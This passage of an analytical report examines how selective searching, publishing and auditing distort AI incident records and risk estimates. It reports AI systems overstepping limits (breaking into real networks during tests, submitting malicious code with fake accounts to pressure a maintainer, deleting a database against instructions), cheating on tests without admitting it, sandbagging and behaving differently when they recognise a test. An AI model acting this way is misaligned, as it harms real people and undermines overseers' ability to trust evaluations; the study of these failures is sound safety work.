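| Unequal reporting misdirects patrols | Simulated for Bogotá | Unequal reporting measured; its effect on patrols not measured |

The mathematics shows what happens if the links in the loop hold, and field studies have examined some of the links separately. But nobody appears to have followed a police department through the whole loop, from records to forecasts to patrols and back to records, for long enough to see whether the error grows.

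## Which AI systems get inspected, and does it show in the records?

An AI developer with stored transcripts can search the same ones twice. If the second search finds more incidents, the system's behavior cannot be the reason, because the transcripts have not changed. The effect of searching on the number of recorded incidents is therefore easier to observe in AI than in policing, where officers cannot go back and patrol a street as it was last year.

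### Searching the same transcripts again

In 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, searched its cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks a simulated network, for cases where Claude had broken into real systems. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but an error in tests built by an outside partner had given it access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also came from tests with internet access. Staff noticed that set in August while assembling material for the independent evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

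Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Earlier searching had raised the count from three to four, but this search did not raise it further, presumably because there was little left that the method could find.

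The apparent rate depends heavily on how widely one searches. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 21 per million, while four in 481 million is about 0.008 per million, roughly 2,500 times lower. Neither figure measures the rate in ordinary use, because Anthropic chose the first batch for cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access and included many other kinds of material in the second.

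The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out what they can do. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. In the most severe case, which AISI (2026) later investigated, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

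The AI Incident Database lists the episode as Incident 1633, and its summary mentions 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts test runs instead, and reports that Mythos 5 overstepped the limits in nine of 43. An analyst could therefore count one incident, nine or 19.

The problem here is worse than the comparison with policing suggests, because inspecting an AI system can produce the incident as well as the record. These attacks happened only because somebody ran a test, whereas a burglary discovered by a patrol would have happened anyway.

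### Who publishes what

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how the mix of sources shapes a whole collection. It contains public reports about AI agents, systems that act through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, leaving 487 records. The registry also records how each event became public and whether anyone suffered real harm.

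| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that a researcher or vendor disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Disclosures and demonstrations make up 285 of the records, or 59%, and only five of them involve real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202 records. Overall, 38% of the records involve harm, but that share depends mainly on how many flaws researchers published. If they had published half as many, it would have been about 53%, with almost the same number of harmful events.

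A single website noticeably changes the share of records that involve real harm. Kumar and colleagues base most of their analysis on 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involve real harm. The largest source, the independent research site embracethered.com, supplied 75 of the records, none of them with real harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources, which supplied about half of the records, raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues write that their counts "track who publishes", and they rule out using the registry for vendor rankings or deployment-risk scores.

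Most of the apparent link between autonomy and harm disappears after adjusting for the sources of the records, but an analyst who ignored that warning might conclude from the raw shares that autonomy is dangerous. In the group of 336, the share of records with real harm is 8% for assistants, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. However, most of the records about assistants are flaws that researchers reported, while more than half of those about fully autonomous agents are field events. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalog as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, and got 42% for assistants, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

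That does not prove that autonomy is harmless. Fully autonomous agents may appear more often in field events because they cause more of them, in which case the adjustment removes part of a real effect. The adjustment also rests on very small numbers in places. It is safer to conclude that the registry data cannot establish whether autonomy is harmful, even though the raw percentages seem to.

Companies' incentives probably affect the mix too. Sean McGregor, executive director of the AI Incident Database, discussed them at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST in May 2026. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) describes security as the commercially simpler area, because companies work together on flaws to make their products more secure. It describes accidents as harder, because data that help prevent the next one can also matter in a product liability case. This may be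 one reason the registry has 199 disclosed flaws and only 92 failures without an attacker. Another possible explanation is that agents have a great many security holes.

One curator assigned or settled the registry's labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Neither problem affects the finding that half of the main group comes from ten websites.

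### Who submits incidents to the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database depends even more on a few people. Its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, is credited with more than half of all new incidents, and the AI Incident Database leaderboard shows the same pattern for individual reports, the articles that document each incident:

| Contributor | Reports submitted |
|---|---|
| Daniel Atherton | 3,336 |
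| Anonymous | 934 |
| Khoa Lam | 417 |

Atherton made 57% of all submissions by mid-2026. The share would be 54% using McGregor's higher total of 6,173 reports in May. The 121 named contributors other than Atherton and Lam submitted fewer than ten reports each on average. Anonymous submissions may come from any number of people.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed the database as it stood in March 2025, with 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. A handful of people had already submitted hundreds of reports each, while most submitters had contributed one. The top submitters were current or former editors. Developers hardly contributed. Editors had tagged 163 reports as official responses to an incident, but no developer or deployer appeared to have submitted any of them directly.

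Contributors mostly pick from stories that somebody else has already published, so they are not auditors. But there are few of them, which makes the number of new incidents depend heavily on how much each person adds. If Atherton added half as many incidents next year and nobody filled the gap, the number would fall by more than a quarter, and a chart of it would appear to show AI harm declining. The search for Kosovo cases in 2026 had the opposite effect, raising the number. Having few contributors doesn't prove that the selection is skewed, because one diligent reader could in principle cover the news more evenly than a hundred casual ones.

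Reclassifying the incidents does not solve this, because it cannot add incidents that nobody submitted. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* sorts 1,600 incidents by cause, type of harm and severity, and warns that voluntary reporting inevitably brings some sampling bias.

### Which companies appear

*Whose Risks Count?* compares 1,901 incidents with company filings. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the incidents, an average of about 290 each. The other 140 companies account for the remaining 24%, an average of just over three each.

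The study's design affects which companies appear on this list. Its researchers started with 9,001 incidents from three databases and kept those involving a company that files reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and had filed both before and after the incident. Three-quarters of the incidents were excluded because they didn't involve a company that files with the SEC. OpenAI is missing because it was still private, although the databases link it to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

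The restriction also changed which dangers look most common. Misuse, such as fraud with cloned voices, makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901. For 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse cases, the records include no name for any organization that provided or deployed the system. Scammers rarely disclose which tools they used, so a risk estimate organized by company will miss much of the misuse, and the makers of the tools that scammers prefer will look safer than they are.

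The filings are a second set of records, selected by a different rule. US law requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Two language models sorted the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, with checks by human coders, to show whether each company had disclosed the type of risk involved in its incident. For half of the incidents, the company had disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing.

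The gap was widest for harms to society, such as disinformation. Filings covered the relevant risk for only 2% of these harms, compared with 67% of system failures, such as malfunctions and security flaws. Companies reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. Someone who read only the filings would think AI risk was mainly about products breaking, while the databases contain a great deal of fraud and disinformation.

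The share of incidents whose risk type never appears in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies began to list many more types of AI risk after the release of ChatGPT, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and only 1% of incidents led to a revision that referred to the technology, product or harm involved. The fall may therefore reflect longer lists of risks rather than greater candor about incidents. Trends in the databases can likewise reflect changes in what people record rather than in what happens.

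### What attracts inspectors

The most obvious reason an AI system gets inspected is that it is famous. A story about Google Search or ChatGPT interests readers who have never heard of the software that sorts applications at a regional insurer. Famous products also have more users who might notice a fault and more researchers who already know how they work.

Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied on summaries from the AI Incident Database for some events elsewhere. They consider this a plausible source of uneven coverage but could not measure it, because the registry does not record an event's country or language.

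Access also strongly affects which systems get inspected. Anyone with a credit card can put thousands of questions to a commercial chatbot, but outsiders need the owner's cooperation to test a hospital's triage model or a bank's credit-scoring model. Terms of use can also deter researchers, who could lose their accounts if the terms forbid the kind of probing an audit involves.

Anyone can download and run a model with open weights, so testers don't need the developer's permission to inspect it. AISI and its US counterpart CAISI have tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, and AISI has compared two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. Open weights therefore make testers more likely to discover incidents, but they leave the developer with fewer records of real use, because it can't see what people do with a model they run on their own machines.

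A developer's openness also attracts inspection. AISI describes its model security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a voluntary collaboration. In the titles and summaries on its blog up to late October 2026, four posts mention Anthropic models that AISI had tested or investigated, and three mention OpenAI models. None mentions a model from Google, Meta or xAI. This is a rough measure, since AISI does not always name the models it tests, and it has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. But anyone compiling incidents from public test reports would find far more about Anthropic and OpenAI.

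When developers publish details of their testing, readers can also see what nobody tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out what eight developers tested before releasing their models. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it describes detailed tests of biological risk but no internal or external evaluation of chemical risk, so the absence of a finding on chemical weapons would mean very little. If a developer publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell what was left untested.

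This gives companies a reason not to search for incidents. Anthropic has four break-ins on record because it searched its own test transcripts and published what it found, while a company that had never searched would have none.

### How much of the pattern is selection?

Selection certainly affected which incidents Anthropic found, because its repeated search turned up one that the first search had missed in the same transcripts. The effect is nearly as clear in the registry, where leaving out one website changes the share of harmful events by seven percentage points. Both cases establish the direction of the effect but not its typical size. Four incidents at one company cannot show what share of incidents other developers overlook.

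The concentration on five companies is much weaker evidence. If each of the five had, on average, 90 times as much AI use as each of the other 140, equal risk and equal inspection would produce the observed split. That is entirely possible for companies whose search engines and social networks serve billions of people. The databases contain no measure of use, and a single measure would not suffice, because Tesla's cars and Alphabet's search results cause different kinds of harm. Without such data, nobody can tell how much of the 90-fold difference comes from use, risk or inspection.

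Contributor concentration shows how much one person's choices could distort the database, and the Kosovo cluster shows that they sometimes do. But concentration doesn't show how far the database differs from one that a larger group would have compiled.

Models do differ, and the differences appear when one inspector tests several models in the same way. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from an AISI study that ran each model 475 times on cyber tests. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model took a shortcut outside the task's scope or against the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce if the runs were independent. The smaller gap between GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) could easily be due to chance.

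### What an audit score measures

Giving every model the same tests removes the bias toward famous models, at least among those tested. But the auditor still chooses the scenarios, and a score is an average over that choice:

audit score = the sum, over scenarios, of the scenario's share of the test × the model's failure rate in it

Auditors usually seek out difficult situations, since they learn little from a test that no model fails. To calculate the failure rate in ordinary use, one would have to weight each scenario by its share of real use and include the situations the auditor left out.

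Suppose an auditor tests two AI agents in 25 equally weighted scenarios and finds that agent P cheats in 1% of runs and agent Q in 70% (these figures are invented). The test doesn't establish that Q cheats on 70% of its users' tasks, but it is much stronger evidence that Q cheats more than P. Because P averages 1%, it cannot have cheated in more than 25% of runs in any one scenario. To average 70%, Q must have exceeded 25% in at least 15 scenarios. Q would therefore cheat less than P only for a user whose work resembled a minority of the scenarios.

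Rankings are less reliable when the gap is smaller. If P cheated in 4% of runs and Q in 8%, P would still rank first. But P could average 4% over 25 scenarios by cheating every time in one and never in the others. The ranking would then badly mislead a customer who mostly needed that kind of work.

A ranking can even flip, as another example with invented figures shows:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
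| Failure rate in coding tasks | 2% | 10% |
| Failure rate in research tasks | 20% | 4% |
| Score if the test is half coding, half research | 11% | 7% |
| Rate if real use is 90% coding, 10% research | 3.8% | 9.4% |

Model Y scores better than the other model on the test but fails more than twice as often in use. This happens because the auditor chose a different mix of tasks from the one customers bring, not because either model changed or the scoring was wrong.

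Some tests leave out whole categories of failure. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker has hidden an instruction in material that an AI agent reads. The cases correspond to only three of the registry's twelve types of target: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents. None corresponds to the registry's 92 failures that involved no attacker, so an agent could score perfectly on InjecAgent and still fail in those ways. In one such failure, in July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database although its instructions forbade changes.

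The AISI cyber tests also show that it can be hard for an auditor to recognize a failure. Asking the model is easy but unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. If two models cheated equally often, an auditor who counted only confessions would record a lower rate for the one that confessed less.

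### Models that recognize a test

A speed camera that drivers can see measures how they drive past cameras. Audits have the same problem if a model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently. Suppose it recognizes a share q of the test runs. Then

recorded failure rate = q × rate when it recognizes the test + (1 − q) × rate when it does not

Suppose a model fails 2% of the time when it recognizes that it is being tested and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 75% of test runs, its recorded failure rate is 4%. If its successor has the same two failure rates but recognizes 95% of test runs, the recorded rate falls to 2.4%. An auditor would report a 40% improvement even though users would see no difference between the two versions.

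In December 2025 AISI published an auditing game in which it evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. In April 2026 the institute reported how much an open-source agent called OpenClaw had learned about its surroundings from inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on AISI's research platform. Despite some precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent with that much information could easily work out that it was in a test.

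However, the recorded rate doesn't necessarily fall when a model recognizes a test. The model may decide that nothing is real and the usual limits therefore don't apply, which would make it behave worse than in ordinary use. Mythos 5 reasoned much like this in the July incident, although its targets were real.

AISI examined that reasoning by replaying the incident in simulations, and published the results in October 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. Correcting that belief should have reduced the attacks if it was driving them, but the attack rate did not fall when the model was told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that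 an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar patterns, though less prominently.

The replay is a good argument against assuming that a model that mentions a simulation would have behaved better in a real situation, and so against discarding every such run. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. But their evidence comes mainly from one kind of scenario, and the replays were themselves simulations, so a model could have doubted what it was told about the target.

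The newer Claude models in the replay attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of the test explains the drop. Either would lower the attack rate, so a newer model's lower score is ambiguous evidence that it is safer until auditors can make tests that models cannot distinguish from real use. Comparing only the runs in which no model mentions a test would help a little, but a model can recognize a test without saying so, and the remaining runs may be unusual in other ways.

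## What do current risk estimates correct for?

The simplest risk estimates based on incident records do not separate growth in harm from growth in use, press attention or inspection. More careful estimates divide by use or media attention, but they still do not correct for inspection effort.

### Counts and shares

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey of AI by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports as a chapter highlight that the AIID recorded 362 documented incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. It also charts AIM's monthly totals, which peaked at 435 in January 2026, and describes the increase in both databases as "consistent and sharp". It notes that the AIID leans toward English-language media and highly visible cases, but it does not adjust these raw counts for use or inspection.

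These figures show that the databases added more records, not that AI became more dangerous or even that harm became more common. The AIID's increase of 129 incidents amounts to two or three more a week, which one busy editor could add. The agreement between the two databases is also weaker evidence than it looks because, according to Mengesha and colleagues, they probably share many of their news sources.

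In a survey of business leaders in the same chapter, the share of organizations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, although among those organizations the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This does not contradict the databases, because the survey would miss most harm to the public, such as deepfake scams. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes an earlier version of the AIID series and notes that the totals for past years keep changing. A later search for old cases can therefore change the trend.

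The OECD corrects for media attention by dividing incidents by all AI news. On AIM's main page, the OECD says that incidents get more coverage than before but have fallen as a share of AI events in the news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation of the OECD's system, describes that share as stable, so the apparent surge disappears in both accounts.

Comparing incidents with all AI news is a sensible check, but the volume of AI news is a poor measure of AI use. Suppose the press covers 10,000 AI events in one year, 300 of them incidents, and 20,000 the next year, 500 of them incidents. The proportion of incidents falls from 3% to 2.5%. If the additional events were mostly product launches and stock sales, the fall would not be evidence that AI had become safer.

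Shares of incidents by type can also mislead. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the proportion of AIID incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of all incidents. A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures. If the share had dropped from 30% to 20% between 2024 and 2025 (invented figures), the number of such incidents would still have risen from 70 to 72, because the total number of incidents grew. The AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges that it records many deepfake scams because the press covers them heavily.

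### Harm per conversation

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate changes in harm from changes in use, with a method that draws on epidemiology. The analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods and compares how fast they grew. When exposure is rising, the trend is "Mitigating" if harm per unit of exposure is falling and "Escalating" if it is rising too. Two other labels apply when exposure is falling, and a fifth, "Unclassifiable", applies when the evidence is too weak.

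The method sorts evidence into four tiers, and the weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result.

| Tier | Basis of the estimate | Example from Mengesha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Mandatory US reports of self-driving car crashes |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm |
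| 3 | A plausible range from experts | Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors (experts still needed) |
| 4 | No estimate | AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms |

An analyst should also abstain if the experts cannot agree, or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

The main example concerns US conversations in which someone seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of them the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them. Nobody publishes a complete count, so Mengesha and colleagues built a Tier 2 estimate in three steps:

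1. They combined ChatGPT's reported user numbers with its share of chatbot web traffic and the proportion of its users in the US. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of those users have a relevant conversation each week. The percentage comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
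3. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot's response was undesirable: 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
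| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |

The estimates suggest that total harm rose by two-thirds, while chatbots became considerably safer per conversation. The databases alone would suggest a six- to tenfold increase.

Both AIID entries from 2024 concern individual suicides. Of the 12 from 2025, six are individual cases, three are the safety tests, and three are general accounts, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. Individual cases and relevant conversations both tripled, so the number of cases per conversation did not change. With so few cases, the match could be a coincidence. In AIM, removing duplicates and general accounts left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

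The harm totals from these entries are even less reliable. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model assign a range of harm to every AIID entry, and the total jumped from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries. One was an outside assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm, and the other was an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, apparently the same announcement that supplied the 0.15%. OpenAI's figure covers people in distress, not harmful answers, and it exists only because OpenAI looked for such conversations and published the result. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini.

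The AIID matches should not have produced a trend, because the method's software reports none if either period has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless describe the database figures as showing the same direction of change as their main estimate. The inconsistency does not affect the final result, because the database total serves only as a minimum, and even 110,025 is far below 4 million.

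### How much depends on OpenAI's tests

Almost all of the improvement comes from the third step. User numbers and the 0.15% affect harm and exposure alike, so errors in them largely cancel when one is divided by the other. That leaves the assumed drop in undesirable responses from 60% to 8%, weighted by the number of conversations each month.

OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to elicit bad answers, and it says the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The estimates of 2.4 and 4 million harmful conversations may therefore be much too high. The estimated trend could still be right if answers in ordinary conversations improved by the same proportion as answers in the test conversations.

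OpenAI estimates that its latest safeguards and model update cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, close to the 60% reduction that Mengesha and colleagues assume between September and October. The earlier drop they assume, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's other evidence. Clinicians compared 630 responses to difficult conversations and found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, whereas the assumed rates imply a reduction of 87%.

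In a rough recalculation that assumes undesirable answers fell by only 52%, starting in August 2025, harmful conversations make up about 42% of relevant ones that year instead of 33%. The total is about 5 million. Harm per conversation still falls, but by 30% rather than 44%.

OpenAI also uses the same written guides to teach its models what a good answer looks like and to track their performance. Newer models may therefore have improved more on the test than on other tasks. Applying the same test to old and new models does not remove that bias, because only the new models were trained with the guides.

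Mengesha and colleagues use a simulation to express their uncertainty. They allow each harm estimate to be off by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then repeatedly draw values from those ranges. The resulting weights are 59% for "Mitigating", 32% for "Unclassifiable" and 10% for "Escalating". The analyst sets the size of these error factors by judgment, and the method has no separate term for a change in inspection.

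### When a bias does not cancel

A constant chance of being recorded distorts the level of a count but not its growth, because

recorded growth = true growth × (chance of being recorded in the second year ÷ chance in the first year)

The last factor equals 1 only if the chance of being recorded stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues state this condition when they say that stable biases cancel under a fixed measurement protocol. But running the same search every year fixes only one part of the protocol. If auditors double their testing between searches, the next search will pick up the additional discoveries.

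The following table takes the estimated conversations from the self-harm case and adds invented chances of being recorded.

| | 2024 | 2025, same auditing | 2025, twice the chance of being recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 12 million |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| Records per 100,000 harmful conversations | 1 | 1 | 2 |
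| Expected records | 24 | 40 | 80 |
| Records per million relevant conversations | 6 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

If auditing stays constant, the records correctly show a 44% fall in harm per conversation. If harm becomes twice as likely to be recorded, they show an 11% rise, and the classification changes from "Mitigating" to "Escalating" even though the chatbots behaved identically in both versions of 2025. An 80% increase in the chance of being recorded would be enough to hide the whole improvement.

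The real databases appear to have crossed that threshold. If the estimates of harmful conversations are roughly right, the AIID had 0.8 matching entries per million harmful conversations in 2024 and 3 in 2025, a 3.6-fold increase. In AIM the increase was almost sixfold, though duplicates inflate it. Safety tests explain only part of this. Without the three safety-test entries in the AIID, its increase would still be 2.7-fold. Lawsuits and press interest after the first suicides probably account for much of the rest. The database entries therefore cannot show the trend in harm, even after adjusting for use, however good the estimate built from OpenAI's figures is.

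Some changes in recording are easy to spot. For cyberattacks on large financial firms, Mengesha and colleagues consulted yearly reports by the telecoms company Verizon. Recorded breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attribute the fall largely to chance and to changes in which organizations supplied Verizon with data, and they decline to classify the trend.

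Scams that use deepfakes to sell fake investments present a similar difficulty. The FBI's complaint center first included a section on AI in its 2025 report, which linked about 4,400 investment fraud complaints to AI. There is no equivalent figure for 2024, so nobody can say how much that number grew. Mengesha and colleagues instead looked at all investment fraud complaints, which rose from 48,000 to 73,000, and again left the trend unclassified. Leaving a trend unclassified is reasonable when the way complaints are recorded has changed, but someone has to notice the change first.

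### Reports of scheming on social media

One study of AI agents tried to correct for a rise in public discussion, which is easier to measure than a rise in auditing. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for real cases of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. They also included related behavior, such as an agent deleting files against instructions.

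The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from X, formerly Twitter, where users post screenshots of what their AI systems have done. Each post mentioned AI alongside words suggesting scheming or shock, and contained an image or a link to a chat. A fast language model discarded about 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. A score of at least 5 meant that scheming or something like it was more plausible than an ordinary error. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

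The monthly count of incidents rose from 65 to 319, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same months, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. Incidents therefore almost tripled relative to discussion of scheming. The increase is far too large to be random variation in the daily counts, but a significance test cannot distinguish more scheming from more reporting.

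This design has an advantage over the AIID because it used one search and one scoring system for the whole period, so the search effort didn't change partway through. However, the evidence comes from users' posts, and users' behavior could have changed. People who have seen a screenshot of a misbehaving agent go viral may watch their own agents more carefully and know what evidence to post. That would raise the share of posts with convincing evidence, which the researchers found rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. On the other hand, dividing by the amount of discussion could remove part of a real increase, because people also talk more about scheming when there is more of it.

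The larger gap is that the study doesn't correct for use. Several new agents and coding models, including OpenClaw, came out during those months, and the study didn't measure how many people used them or for how long. If use of agents roughly tripled, that could explain all of the growth that increased discussion doesn't. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changes in reporting could explain the rise, and that their method cannot reliably track how prone models are to scheme.

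The count of 698 incidents depends heavily on the scoring threshold. 516 of them scored exactly 5, so requiring a 6 would have left 182. Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other, but that test covered just 52 posts. The true number of incidents is probably much higher than 698, because many users never post what happened and companies often forbid posting.

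Later figures suggest that growth was uneven. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) summarizes news that the Loss of Control Observatory, a follow-up to the study, counted over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice June's figure. That puts June at roughly 150 to 200. If the observatory kept the same method, the monthly count fell by a third to a half between March and June, then recovered in July. The OECD's page is itself an entry in AIM, so news coverage of the observatory's count also raised AIM's count.

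### An incident index for insurers

Insurers would like a measure of AI risk equivalent to road deaths per mile driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attempts one by dividing an index of generative AI incidents by an index of generative AI use, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: AIID entries, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. The disclosures include banned accounts, content the companies removed, and reports of suspected child abuse material. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending.

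From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so recorded incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. If safety did not improve, the chance of an incident being recorded would have to have fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That would be a large drop, but the usage index also has problems. For example, computing volume rises when models reason for longer over the same question.

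The paper acknowledges that spending on detection affects the company figures but does not adjust the numbers for it. Instead, it recalculates the ratio with one or two series left out, and the ratio falls in 44 of 45 combinations. The exception uses only company disclosures on the incident side.

| Series in the incident index | Growth, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|
| All four | 3.8-fold |
| Without OpenAI's disclosures | 2.5-fold |
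| Without the AIID | 5.9-fold |
| Company disclosures only | 146-fold |

The 146-fold rise mostly reflects missing data for 2023, so it is not evidence of a surge in harm. An index of company disclosures will rise this way whenever a company starts detecting or publishing something new. A single policy decision can have a similar effect. In 2024 OpenAI removed a feature that let users make shared chats discoverable, and the resulting bulk removal of links made up more than 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. The paper excludes those removals.

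Recalculating the result without one or two of the sources shows whether it depends on them, but not whether all the sources are biased. According to the paper, the AIID may miss a growing share of incidents as AI failures become routine, which would exaggerate the fall in incidents per use. Better detection by companies would understate the fall. The paper also argues that its estimate is cautious because the company figures include harms that the companies prevented. That argument holds only if prevented harms became a larger share of the total, since a constant share would not change the index's growth.

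The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by about 12%. The true rate of violations per message would have fallen by about 42% if OpenAI had become 50% better at detecting them over that year, and would not have changed if it had become 12% worse.

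## Do incident records decide where auditors look next?

Incident records can be skewed without any feedback. If auditors tested the same famous chatbots every year, regardless of what the databases contained, the records would overstate those chatbots' danger by about the same factor each time. A feedback loop arises only if recorded incidents also lead to more inspection of the same place or system. Predictive policing software made that step automatic. In AI, it depends on decisions by regulators, test designers, journalists and developers, and the evidence differs for each group.

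### Regulators, test designers and journalists

Regulators outside AI often use records to decide where to look. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection. Public inspectors have too few staff to visit everyone, so they are more likely to start from a complaint or a rule of thumb about risk. Under the EU AI Act, a report of a serious incident likewise triggers an investigation. But as Mengesha and colleagues point out, nobody has to combine or publish these reports, so outsiders cannot tell how often an investigation finds further incidents.

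In one clear case, an audit changed what a government body measured. The US standards agency NIST regularly tests commercial face recognition systems, but for years it did not check whether errors differed between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it began checking only after *Gender Shades*, an outside audit of face analysis products published in 2018. NIST then found that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. By following the earlier record, the agency found a large problem it had overlooked, so following records is sometimes right.

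Test designers also use incident records to decide what to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that staff had seen while using a long-running model internally. The company's existing tests had not covered these failures, so it paused access and used them to write new tests. Anthropic also wrote new tests after Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had never tested a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted scope. The new tests include such an exercise, as well as situations based on other companies' incidents.

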